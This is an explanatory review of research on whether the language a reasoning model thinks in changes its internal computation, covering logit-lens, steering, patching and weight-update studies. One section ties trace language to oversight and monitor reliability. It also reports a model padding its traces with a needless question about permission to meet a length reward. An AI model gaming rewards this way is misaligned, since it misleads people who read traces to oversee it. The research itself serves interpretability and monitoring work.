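# Whether the language a model reasons in is a surface feature or reflects its underlying representations

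## What does it mean to call the reasoning language a surface feature?

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. In most openly released models, the trace is in English even when the question is in French or Swahili. Several research groups have made such models reason in other languages, by prompting or further training, and they disagree about what this changes. Some think that only the wording of the trace changes and the underlying process stays the same. Others see signs that the process changes too. Most of the evidence comes from 2025 and 2026 studies of open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and it may not apply to the larger closed models.

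One problem in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) is to find how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. A model reasoning in English might write, "The least common multiple of 3, 4 and 5 is 60. The next multiple is 120, which is over 100. So there is only one." In French, it might write, "Le plus petit commun multiple de 3, 4 et 5 est 60. Le multiple suivant est 120, ce qui dépasse 100. Il n'y en a donc qu'un." A bilingual reader would call these the same reasoning in different words. It is harder to tell whether the model's internal calculation of 60 was also the same in both languages.

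### How a model writes a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long vector of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation, at that layer. In models of this kind, a hidden state depends on the token and everything before it, but not on later tokens (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). The model uses the final hidden state to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

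A model's weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. They change during training but not while the model answers a question. Two kinds of training matter here. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example texts, such as worked solutions in French. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward is usually for correct final answers, and sometimes also for reasoning traces that stay in one language.

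The trace is part of the calculation. Once the model has written "60", that token is input for everything that follows. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, compares written steps to an external memory. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a similar account but adds that later steps don't always use what the trace contains.

Some direct evidence indicates that models work out intermediate results as they write. Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a value from a model's hidden states. Before the reasoning trace began, the probes identified an intermediate result about half the time and the final answer 18% of the time. Within the trace, they were right 95–100% of the time. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and found somewhat higher figures before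 the trace, 64% and 32%. But replacing the early hidden states never changed the intermediate value the model later wrote. That check covered only 40 pairs of problems, so it is suggestive at best.

### Why something inside the model must differ

A model that reasons in French produces different tokens than it would in English, and it takes those tokens as input, so its hidden states differ from the first French word onwards. Calling the reasoning language a "surface feature" would therefore be false if it meant that nothing inside the model changes with the language.

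One might wonder whether the differences could cancel out, so that two texts end in the same hidden state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this almost surely does not happen. Write r(s; θ) for the final hidden state at the last token of a text s, in a model with weights θ. If the weights start at random values from a continuous distribution and go through any finite number of ordinary training steps, then with probability one

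s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ).

The proof uses the squared distance between the two hidden states, which is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. It is not zero everywhere, because one can easily construct weights that give the two texts different states, and training does not move the weights into the measure-zero set where the states are equal. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same state.

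The theorem doesn't show that the model solves the problem differently in French and English. It implies that the two traces produce different hidden states, but it implies the same for two English traces that differ by a comma, and nobody thinks that a comma changes how the model solves the problem. Suppose that, just after the model has found the least common multiple, its hidden state is roughly a sum, h = c + u, where c carries the content (the result is 60, and the next step is to look for multiples up to 100) and u carries the language and the wording. The French and English states could then share the same c and differ only in u, which would satisfy the theorem. Real hidden states may not divide this neatly, but the question is still whether the part used to solve the problem differs between languages, or only the part used to put the solution into words.

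### Three views and what they predict

The **surface view** is that changing the reasoning language changes the wording but leaves the problem-solving computation essentially the same. Someone who holds this view can accept that the layers near the input and output have to handle French differently from English, and that a model with poor French may misread a question or write a wrong word and then build on it. But the view is wrong if the middle layers solve the problem in a different way when the language changes.

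Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) come close to this position in *ReasonXL*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to reason in German, French, Italian or Spanish, found that it mostly kept its abilities in other languages, and called the shift "largely superficial". Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, describe a "largely language-agnostic reasoning core". *x1* (2026) uses "surface" in a weaker sense when it calls a model fine-tuned on translated traces a "surface-level multilingual reasoner", on the grounds that the training added no outside knowledge. Training could add no outside knowledge and still change the model's computation a lot.

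The **English-centred view** is that English shapes the internal computation whatever language the model writes. In its more defensible form, the middle layers represent quantities and relations in a form close to English words, because most of the training text was English, and the model converts other languages into this form and back. The view does not require the model to silently compose English sentences. Lasbordes and colleagues cite two studies in its favour. Wendler and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens, which reads a hidden state as if it were the final one to see which tokens it makes most likely. They found that the intermediate states of the Llama-2 models pass through an English-like region before they settle on the target language. Schut and colleagues (2025) added vectors to the hidden states to steer the output, and found that in several languages, vectors derived from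 English worked better than vectors derived from the language itself.

On the **dependence view**, the reasoning language changes both how the model works on a problem and how it words that work. One possible cause is the training text, which differs between languages in content and in habits of explanation. Starting a trace in French may therefore make the model more likely to use a different method or to make fewer checks. A serious version of this view predicts that differences would remain even between two languages in which the model was equally fluent and equally well trained.

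In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason in Japanese and applied the logit lens. Jinnai concluded that control of the reasoning language is not a surface-level effect, but called the method suggestive rather than causal. Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026) add a different kind of evidence in *Isolating the Language Shell*. They found that training on the same worked solutions in different languages led to different accuracy in one of two small models.

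The table shows what each view predicts in the kinds of experiment researchers have run. A weight update is the change in a model's weights over a stage of training, and a specialist is a copy of a base model fine-tuned on traces in one language.

| Evidence | Surface view | English-centred view | Dependence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | Alike across languages in the middle layers, different near the input and output | Largest in the layers that convert to and from English-like states | Different in the middle layers as well |
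| Activations | Middle layers nearly match for a trace and its translation | Middle layers lean towards English words even during a French trace | Middle layers differ in what they hold about the problem |
| Interventions on layers | Specialists can exchange middle layers without harm | Layers or vectors from English work better than those from the written language | Exchanged middle layers disturb the reasoning or change the method |
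| Accuracy | Equal, given equal training and equal understanding of the question | Highest in English | Unequal even after equal training, and the best language may vary by task |
| Transfer | A skill learned in one reasoning language serves them all | Skills carry over best from English | Skills carry over in part |
| Trace content | The same steps, translated | Steps that follow English habits | Different steps, checks or mistakes |

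The surface view and the English-centred view can both be true. In terms of the sum above, the surface view requires c to be the same in the English and French traces, and the English-centred view requires this shared c to resemble the states from which the model writes English words. The same c can meet both requirements, so English-like states in the middle of a French trace are not evidence against the surface view. The surface view does conflict with the dependence view, though much of that disagreement is about degree.

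Accuracy is probably the weakest of these tests, because all three views are compatible with a model doing worse in Swahili. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) notes that one early error in a non-English step can carry through the whole chain, and this could happen even if the model used the same internal mechanisms to solve the problem in each language. Equal accuracy doesn't settle the question either, since two different methods can be equally accurate.

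### Why open models default to English

More training text is in English than in any other language, and Jinnai points out that this is especially true of text written to teach reasoning. Rewards for correct answers do little to offset this imbalance. Wang and colleagues observe that training usually scores the final answer and leaves the trace unconstrained, so the model can reason in whatever language helps it reach a correct answer.

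RL can even shift a model's reasoning out of the language it is being trained to reason in. In a pilot experiment for *Cross-lingual Collapse*, Llama-3.2-3B was trained on Ukrainian prompts with RL meant to make it reason in the target language, but its traces still drifted back, mostly to English. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) also reports that reasoning converges on English even when the questions are in other languages.

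Models told to reason in another language sometimes fall back on Chinese. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, gave a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 competition problems in Japanese and told it to reason in Japanese. About 80% of the text in its reasoning traces was Chinese. English and Chinese are the two most common languages in that model's training data.

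### Four ways to change the reasoning language

The simplest way to set the reasoning language is an instruction in the prompt, but this often fails. In tests by Qi and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model used the requested language in 94% of traces on grade-school problems but only 46% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, told a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason in Arabic and got no Arabic traces at any level of difficulty.

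They also found models that stop reasoning in the intended language when the problems get harder. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 99% of its traces in Telugu on the easiest problems but only 12% on the next level up. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 42% between the two levels, but the 42% mostly reflects traces that weren't in Telugu. Studies therefore need to report language fidelity, the share of traces in the intended language, alongside accuracy.

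A **prefix** is more reliable. The researcher writes the first words of the trace in the target language, and the model continues from there. Qi and colleagues used a translation of "By request, I will start thinking in", followed by the name of the language. This raised fidelity on AIME from 46% to 98% but lowered accuracy. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) and *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) both combine a prefix with an instruction.

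**Restricted decoding** blocks every token of an unwanted kind when the model picks its next token. Wang and colleagues blocked tokens by script rather than by language, because languages share tokens. The method can keep Latin letters out of an Arabic trace, but it cannot block French while allowing English. *CHERRY* (2026) notes that foreign words spelled in the permitted script still get through. The restriction also overrides choices the model would otherwise make, with mixed results. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), forcing traces into Chinese alone lowered accuracy on one mathematics test and raised it on another.

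The last option is **training**, by SFT, RL or both. Gurgurov and colleagues used SFT to raise the share of their model's traces in the target language from zero to 100%, and then used RL to recover lost accuracy. RL with a language reward is not enough if the model never produces the language. Jinnai gave Qwen-3-8B a short round of SFT on Japanese traces and then rewarded it for reasoning in Japanese. After 15,000 steps, 6 of 192 sampled traces contained any Japanese. A version of the model with extra pre-training on Japanese text reached 100% within a few hundred steps.

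Results from one of these methods need not hold for another. Instructions, prefixes and restricted decoding leave the weights unchanged, so they test how well an existing model reasons in a language in which it has had little practice at reasoning. A poor result may reflect only that lack of practice. Training tests what the model can learn. Kwon and colleagues make this distinction, and it can affect the findings. Lasbordes and colleagues compared native reasoning, where the trace is in the language of the question, with English-pivoted reasoning, where the question and answer are in another language but the trace is in English. After matched training on roughly 10 billion tokens per language, the accuracy gap between the two was much smaller than earlier studies had found with prompts or small training sets.

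Lasbordes and colleagues and Gurgurov and colleagues trained models on French or Swahili reasoning traces that had been machine-translated from English. A model trained on such traces learns French or Swahili wording for reasoning first written in English, which may make the reasoning language look more like a surface feature than it is. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their study. Their models also tended to write in the language they were trained on, so differences in accuracy reflect both the training text and the language the model then used.

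### What hangs on the answer

People read traces to check a model's work, and developers monitor them for signs of misbehaviour. Qi and colleagues argue that a trace is useful for oversight only if the user can read it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, build this into a scoring scheme in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A trace in a different language from the prompt gets zero out of four for legibility, the same as gibberish. It can still get full marks for coverage, which measures whether the translated trace contains all the necessary reasoning.

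A Swahili speaker could have the model reason in English and translate the trace, or have it reason in Swahili. If the surface view is right, the two traces should be about equally informative, and the speaker can choose based on cost and accuracy. If the dependence view is right, the model reasons differently in Swahili and makes different mistakes, so a monitor tested on English traces would need testing again on Swahili ones. Reasoning in English also has risks. Saji and colleagues traced a sizeable share of wrong answers to errors in translating the question.

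Jinnai warns that a readable trace may also be a poor guide to what produced the answer. In that study, 85% of the Japanese model's traces opened with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. Jinnai attributes this to an early stage of training that rewarded only traces above a minimum length, since the question was an easy way to add length. A Japanese speaker could easily read the question and still be misled about why the model wrote it.

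## Do multilingual models share one internal representation across languages?

The surface view requires French and English hidden states to share c, the content part of the sum h = c + u. Before anyone tested this idea on reasoning traces, researchers tested it on shorter text, mostly single words. They checked whether a model represents "flower", "fleur" and "花" in the same way in its middle layers.

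The evidence that languages share a model's middle layers is considerably stronger than the evidence that those layers favor English, though people often conflate the two claims. Sharing means that a word and its translation produce nearly the same state in the middle layers. That state could be closer to English than to any other language, but it could also favor no language.

### Reading the middle layers with the logit lens

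To score the possible next tokens, a model multiplies its final hidden state h by a matrix U, which has one row u_t for each token t in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(u_t · h) / Σ_s exp(u_s · h).

The logit lens applies the same formula to a state from an earlier layer, which is possible because hidden states have the same length at every layer.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used it to look for English inside the Llama-2 models, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" and stops where its Chinese translation should go. They ran the prompt through the 7-billion-parameter model and applied the formula to the last token's hidden state after each of the 32 layers. The early layers gave nothing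 recognisable. In later layers, the most likely word was the English "flower", although the prompt contained only French and Chinese. The correct "花" became the most likely word near the final layer.

The largest model, which has 80 layers, showed a similar pattern. When it translated into Chinese, the probabilities were spread almost evenly over the vocabulary up to layer 40. English words dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese words dominated after that. English was less prominent when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word. Wendler and colleagues suspected tokenization was the reason, because all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with only 13% of the Russian ones.

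Wendler and colleagues measured how closely Llama-2's hidden states lined up with the rows of the unembedding matrix U and found that the alignment stayed low until about layer 70. Much of each state therefore lay in directions that have little effect on the next word. They proposed that the middle layers hold concepts, and that English words lie nearer to these concepts than Chinese words do. They did not conclude that the model translates into English and then into Chinese.

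An example with invented numbers shows how a concept with no language could look English. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, one for the concept FLOWER and one for language, which is positive for English and negative for Chinese. Let the row of U for "flower" be (1, 0.5) and the row for "花" be (0.6, −0.5). The state (2, 0) contains the concept but no language. Its scores are 2.0 for "flower" and 1.2 for "花", so the logit lens makes the English word about 2.2 times as likely as the Chinese one. If later layers move the state to (2, −2), the scores become 1.0 and 2.2, and the Chinese word becomes more likely. The logit lens results would suggest that the model went through English first, even though neither state has an English component.

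The method's main weakness is that it can only describe a state in words from the model's vocabulary, even if the state does not correspond to a word in any language. It also misses anything that has no immediate effect on the next word, which may include intermediate calculations that later layers need.

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) applied three methods to the same hidden states and got three different answers about which language they were in. Two of the methods, the logit lens and a variant called the tuned lens, decode states into words. The third is a statistical model that infers the language from where the states lie, without decoding them. With this third method, languages mix at earlier layers and English is less dominant, so some of the English that the logit lens picks up probably comes from the lens itself.

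### Why English steering vectors worked better

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) made a stronger case for English. They had four open models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared inside the model. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, which the researchers list as trained on English only, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B, and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was built for 23 languages. In Llama and Aya, the English equivalent appeared often for nouns and verbs but seldom for words such as articles and prepositions.

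These counts have the same weakness as any result from the logit lens, so the paper's steering experiment is more informative. A steering vector is a difference between hidden states, for example the average state for sentences about love minus the average for sentences about hate. The researcher adds it to the model's hidden state at some layer while the model writes:

h ← h + γv,

where v is the steering vector and γ sets its strength. If the vector captures the topic, the model should start writing about love.

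Schut and colleagues made topic vectors from sentences in each of five languages, the four above and English. Their dataset had 72 target words, with ten example sentences and ten open-ended prompts per word in every language. A French prompt might be "Il a vu un" ("He saw a"), which "animal" or many other words could follow. They added a topic vector for "animal" and a second vector that pushed the model towards the intended output language. A trial succeeded if the sentence contained the target word and had no stuttering or nonsense.

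English topic vectors generally worked best, even when the prompt and output were both in another language. Schut and colleagues propose that this happens because the models choose content words in a space close to English and convert them to the output language in later layers, so a vector made from English affects that choice directly. They argue that vectors from every language would work about equally well if the space were equally close to all languages.

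Another possible explanation is that topic vectors were largely the same across languages and the English ones were just the cleanest estimates. Vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. Most of the models were trained on more English than any other language, and they split English words into fewer tokens. Llama used an average of 1.4 tokens per English target word and 2.0 per French one. A noisier French vector would steer less well even if the model never used English to write French. Schut and colleagues also cite work by Wu and colleagues (2024) in which English vectors did only as well as those from the target language, or slightly better.

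### Changing the concept and the language separately

Activation patching tests how a hidden state affects a model's output. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, a source and a target. At a chosen layer, they replace a hidden state in the target run with one from the source run, then let the target run continue. If the output changes, the copied state contained information that affects it.

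Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied this to word translation in Llama-2-7B. In their worked example, the target prompt asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese, and the source prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian. They copied the state at the last token of the source prompt, one layer at a time. The output depended on the layer:

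| Layer of the copied state | Most likely output | What the copied state changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Nothing |
| 12–16 | limone ("lemon" in Italian) | The language |
| 17–31 | libro ("book" in Italian) | The language and the concept |

At layers 12 to 16, the copied state already contained the instruction to write Italian but not yet the concept of a book. The model therefore determined the output language before the concept. This order may be specific to translation, because Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues (2025) found the opposite when models recalled facts.

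The experiment left open whether the concept itself was independent of language. The model might represent "book" in one form for all languages, or it might have one representation for the German word, another for the Dutch word, and so on. To find out, Dumas and colleagues averaged hidden states across languages. They took five prompts that translated the same concept, with inputs in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and outputs in Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They averaged the states at the word to be translated and put the result in place of the French word in a French-to-Chinese prompt. If each state is a shared concept c plus a language part u_i, then

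(1/5) Σ (c + u_i) = c + (1/5) Σ u_i.

Averaging a concept's representations across five languages preserves the concept and blurs only the language-specific parts. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would mix five different representations, and the model should translate it badly.

The model translated the averaged state into Chinese better than a state from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the benefit came from mixing languages. One of the five input languages was Chinese, the output language, which may have helped a little. Dumas and colleagues saw the same improvement in several other models, including Llama-2-70B and Aya-23-8B. They also had models write definitions from averaged states. For English definitions, they used no English source prompts. The results were about as good as when they asked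 the models for a definition directly, or better.

The concept and the output language could be changed independently, so the concept was not tied to English or any other language. There is no obvious reason why a model that literally composed the English word would behave this way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that concepts are shared across languages, but it can't show how close they are to English, because a common code that resembled English would survive averaging just as well as a neutral one.

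Patching also has limits. It copies a whole vector, so it can show that the vector contains enough information to change the output, but not which part of the vector matters. When the patched state is an average, it is one the model never produces by itself. Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts, and they note that words with no close equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods), might give different results.

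### Neurons and features that languages have in common

Another approach is to look for parts of a model that it uses in every language. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, did this for 20 open models of up to 9 billion parameters. They defined a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix. A neuron n counts as active on a text x if setting it to zero moves the model's output vector M(x) by at least a threshold σ:

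‖M(x) − M₋ₙ(x)‖ ≥ σ.

The study used 1,000 sentences each in English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. A neuron counted as shared if it was consistently active in all six languages. If it was consistently active in only some of them, even five, it counted as "exclusive" to each of those languages.

Shared and exclusive neurons each made up roughly 0.3% of the total. Removing either group seriously damaged the models, while removing the same number of random neurons barely affected them. Chen and colleagues measured the damage by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In older models such as LLaMA-1-7B, a shared neuron mattered about as much as an exclusive one. In the Qwen2.5 models, removing the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than removing the exclusive ones. Newer models also had more shared neurons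 relative to exclusive ones. Within groups of models from the same family and of similar size, this ratio had an average correlation of 0.92 with multilingual test scores, though a group could be as small as three models.

Chen and colleagues interpret the shared neurons as the basis of abstract thought, but their evidence doesn't show this. A neuron that a model needs in every language might carry concepts, or it might do something more basic, such as keeping the hidden states in a range that later layers can handle. In either case, removing it would raise perplexity in every language.

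In a 2025 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, researchers broke down the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are learned units that tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and traced which features led to the answer. Of the 27 features in the parts of the circuit that they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified circuit for all three.

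They then edited the parts of the calculation one at a time:

- They replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", also from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- They replaced the features that track the language of the text. The model gave the same answer in a different language.

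This goes further than translating a word because the model had to apply an operation, and the same features for that operation worked in three languages. But to turn "opposite" into "synonym", the researchers had to make the synonym features six times as active as normal.

They also compared paragraphs on a range of topics with their translations. For each pair, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. This overlap was low near the input and output and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model. Anthropic concludes in its summary of the research that shared circuitry increases with scale. If that trend continues, findings from small open models may understate the overlap between languages in larger ones.

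*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the antonym test on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with six words in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons strongly encoded the language of the prompt, and tens encoded the concept. The language neurons were spread throughout the model, with a large peak in the final layers, while the concept neurons were in the early and middle layers. This fits the results from Claude, but it also means that the middle layers contain some information about language.

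### Are the shared layers closest to English?

Averaged states, shared neurons and overlapping features all show that languages share something inside the model, but these results would look much the same whether the shared part was neutral or close to English. To tell which it is, researchers have to test the role of English. They can leave English out of the training data, make another language dominant, or check whether other languages are closer to English than to each other.

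Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) did the first and last of these in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model, a second network that imitates the feed-forward blocks in each layer, which process every token separately. The transcoder does this using features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones, so researchers can follow its influence through the model.

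For each feature f, they worked out the share p_l(f) of its active text sequences that were in language l, and computed the entropy

H(f) = −Σ_l p_l(f) log p_l(f),

which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that is active only on Arabic text scores 0, one that is equally active in two of the five languages scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. Average scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. This held for every mixture of languages, and for Llama-3.2-1B, a model they had not trained themselves. It did not hold for much smaller models with only four layers.

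They also trained a model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its scores rose and fell in the same way and peaked at layers 5 and 6. So a model can develop shared middle layers without any English.

The comparison between languages supports the same conclusion. The features of the other languages overlapped with English features by 77% to 84%, and this overlap grew with the share of English in training. They overlapped with each other by 89%. If the models had used English as a hub, each language should have been closer to English than to the rest. A high entropy score also has a limitation, since a feature that responds to commas would be active in all five languages too. Harrasse and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to models with more than 10 billion parameters.

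Evidence from models trained on other mixes of languages suggests that closeness to English comes from the training text. A logit-lens study by Zhong and colleagues (2024), cited by Schut and colleagues, found that two models trained heavily on Japanese leaned towards Japanese instead. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) summarises later research in which models trained on a balanced set of languages relied on those languages.

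The role of English in models trained mostly on English is less clear. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features that represent "large" in all three languages had stronger direct connections to the English word than to the French or Chinese ones. The Transformer Circuits Thread paper describes this as a multilingual representation in which English is the default output. This resembles the invented example above, where a state with no language still scored higher for "flower" than for "花". An English default could explain why the logit lens shows so much English in states that are largely shared. It may also explain some of the steering results, but nobody has tested this on the models that Schut and colleagues used.

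*Shared Doubt* (2026) reports no consensus on whether models map other languages onto a dominant one or onto shared regions that belong to none. The degree of sharing may also vary between languages, as *I play of the cello* (2026) cites evidence that languages with similar structures are more likely to share representations. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) notes that models tend to prefer English-like constructions when writing in other languages. That preference could come from the last layers, or from training text translated from English, even if the underlying concepts are language-neutral.

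For now, it seems most likely that the middle layers are largely shared across languages and that, in models trained mostly on English, they lean towards English. How strongly they lean depends on the model and the method. This gives some support to the surface view and partial support to the more defensible form of the English-centred view.

### From words to reasoning

A few experiments go beyond single words. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied whether models represent that a question rests on a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" They trained probes on hidden states in one language and tested them in seven others. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes transferred worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. The patterns were similar in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

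Even at the best layer, a probe trained on English fell from 89% accuracy in English to 79% in Khmer. Xiao and colleagues could reduce such gaps without further training the model by adding the difference between the two languages' average states. This fits the sum h = c + u, which predicts that languages differ by a roughly fixed offset. A fitted linear map between the languages closed most of the gap. But probes transferred better from Khmer to other languages than from English and other well-resourced languages to Khmer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model's English states include the features it uses for Khmer, along with others that the Khmer states lack. If so, the content part c may contain fewer features in some languages, which would count against the surface view.

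Still, nearly all of this evidence concerns how models represent a word, a sentence or a short question. Over a reasoning trace of thousands of tokens, a model could represent "multiple" and "60" identically in French and English and still choose a different method in each language, or check its work in only one. Researchers have since used patching on models trained for reasoning, and others have followed hidden states through long traces. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, which did the latter, found that predictions in other languages develop in broadly the same way as in English.

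## Which weights change when a model is trained to reason in another language?

A model computes new hidden states for each text but uses the same weights for all of them, so comparing the weights before and after training shows which parts of the model changed as it learned to reason in French. The middle layers matter most here because the surface view, unlike the dependence view, predicts similar changes there for every language.

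Two studies from 2026 examined which weights change when a model is trained to reason in another language. Gurgurov and colleagues found the largest changes near the output. Lasbordes and colleagues found changes of similar size at every depth, and training in different languages changed the middle layers in a similar direction. That similarity is the better evidence that reasoning language is a surface feature, but all the models in that study learned from translations of the same English traces, which may explain it.

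### How much each layer changes

Gurgurov and colleagues started with SmolLM3-3B, which already reasoned in English, and trained a separate copy for each target language. For training data, they used another model, Qwen3-32B, to translate about two million English examples, each with a question, a reasoning trace and an answer. This gave roughly 9 billion tokens per language.

In the SFT stage, each copy went through its data twice. The learning rate, which scales how far the weights move at each training step, was 5 × 10⁻⁵. The RL stage was much lighter, with 20,000 prompts, eight attempts at each, and a learning rate 50 times lower. A correct answer earned 1 point and staying in the target language earned up to 0.2, with further adjustments for format and repetition. For Spanish, the researchers added a penalty to stop the model from putting question marks around ordinary statements.

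To measure the change in a weight matrix W, they computed

‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F,

where ΔW is the weight update and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the original matrix has a norm of 50 and the update has a norm of 1, the relative change is 0.02. They averaged these ratios within each layer, separately for the attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and the feed-forward matrices.

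For both kinds of matrix, the change grew steadily with depth and was largest in the upper third of the model. Nearly all of it came from SFT. The additional change from RL was about a tenth as large and more evenly spread across the layers. The main analysis used the French model, but the Italian, Spanish and German models showed the same growth with depth.

Gurgurov and colleagues connect this pattern to earlier evidence that later layers do language-specific processing. If they are right, training mostly changed how the model puts its reasoning into words, which is close to the surface view. But they measured only the size of each update. A French update and a German update could be equally large in some layer but change its weights in entirely different ways, so the measure can't show whether the middle layers change in the same way across languages.

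These results come from the paper's first version, dated April 2026. The October 2026 version describes a larger corpus, with 11 billion tokens per language, and leaves out the analysis of weights and activations. This doesn't show that the analysis was wrong, but the current version no longer has evidence about where the weights change.

### Do different languages change the weights in the same direction?

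Lasbordes and colleagues trained six specialist models from Qwen3-8B-Base, one each for English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. They started with nearly 500,000 English examples, most of them mathematics or code, and translated them with Gemma-3-27B. When given a long example whole, Gemma often got stuck in loops and sometimes dropped the reasoning trace without warning, so the researchers split the examples into pieces of about 2,000 tokens and translated each piece separately.

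Each specialist was trained on 10 to 11 billion tokens with the same settings, using only SFT. The problems were almost the same for every language. The main exception was Swahili, which takes more tokens to write, so more of its examples exceeded the 32,768-token limit and were removed.

Because the specialists all started from the same weights, their updates can be compared number by number. Let Δᵢ be the update to one layer of specialist i, written out as a single long vector. Two updates at right angles have a cosine of 0. Six specialists make 15 pairs, so the mean cosine for the layer is

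c̄ = (1/15) Σ_{i<j} (Δᵢ · Δⱼ) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δⱼ‖).

The second statistic measures how much of the six updates lies along a single direction. Lasbordes and colleagues stacked the updates as the rows of a matrix and computed its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ₆. The square of σ₁ is the largest amount of the updates' combined squared length that any one direction can capture. The share of variance on this first singular direction is

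s = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₆²).

The model has 36 layers, numbered from 0 to 35. Both statistics were low at the two ends of the model, rose sharply between layers 9 and 13, and stayed high through layer 22. In layers 13 to 22, the mean cosine was about 0.6 and the first direction accounted for 65–74% of the variance. The updates were similar in size at all depths, so small updates don't explain the low agreement at the ends.

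The two statistics carry nearly the same information. Suppose that all six updates have length 1 and that every pair has a cosine of 0.6. The squared singular values are then the eigenvalues of a 6 × 6 table of dot products, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 everywhere else. The largest eigenvalue is 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4, and the other five are 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 each. They add up to 6, so the first direction's share is

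s = (1 + 5 × 0.6) / 6 = 0.67.

If the updates were unrelated, with cosines of zero, the share would be 1/6, or about 17%. Shares of 65–74% correspond to cosines between about 0.58 and 0.69, so the second statistic adds little independent support to the first.

How much agreement is a cosine of 0.6? For two random vectors it would be enormous. A layer of this model has around 200 million weights, and random vectors of that length almost always have a cosine very close to zero. But 0.6 also leaves plenty of room for differences. Suppose that each update is the sum of a part m that all six languages share and a part eᵢ that is particular to one specialist, with all these parts at right angles to one another. If each update has length 1, then

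‖m‖² = 0.6 and ‖eᵢ‖² = 0.4,

so the shared part has a length of about 0.77 and the particular part about 0.63. Even in the layers where the languages agree most, the part that differs is about four-fifths as long as the part they share.

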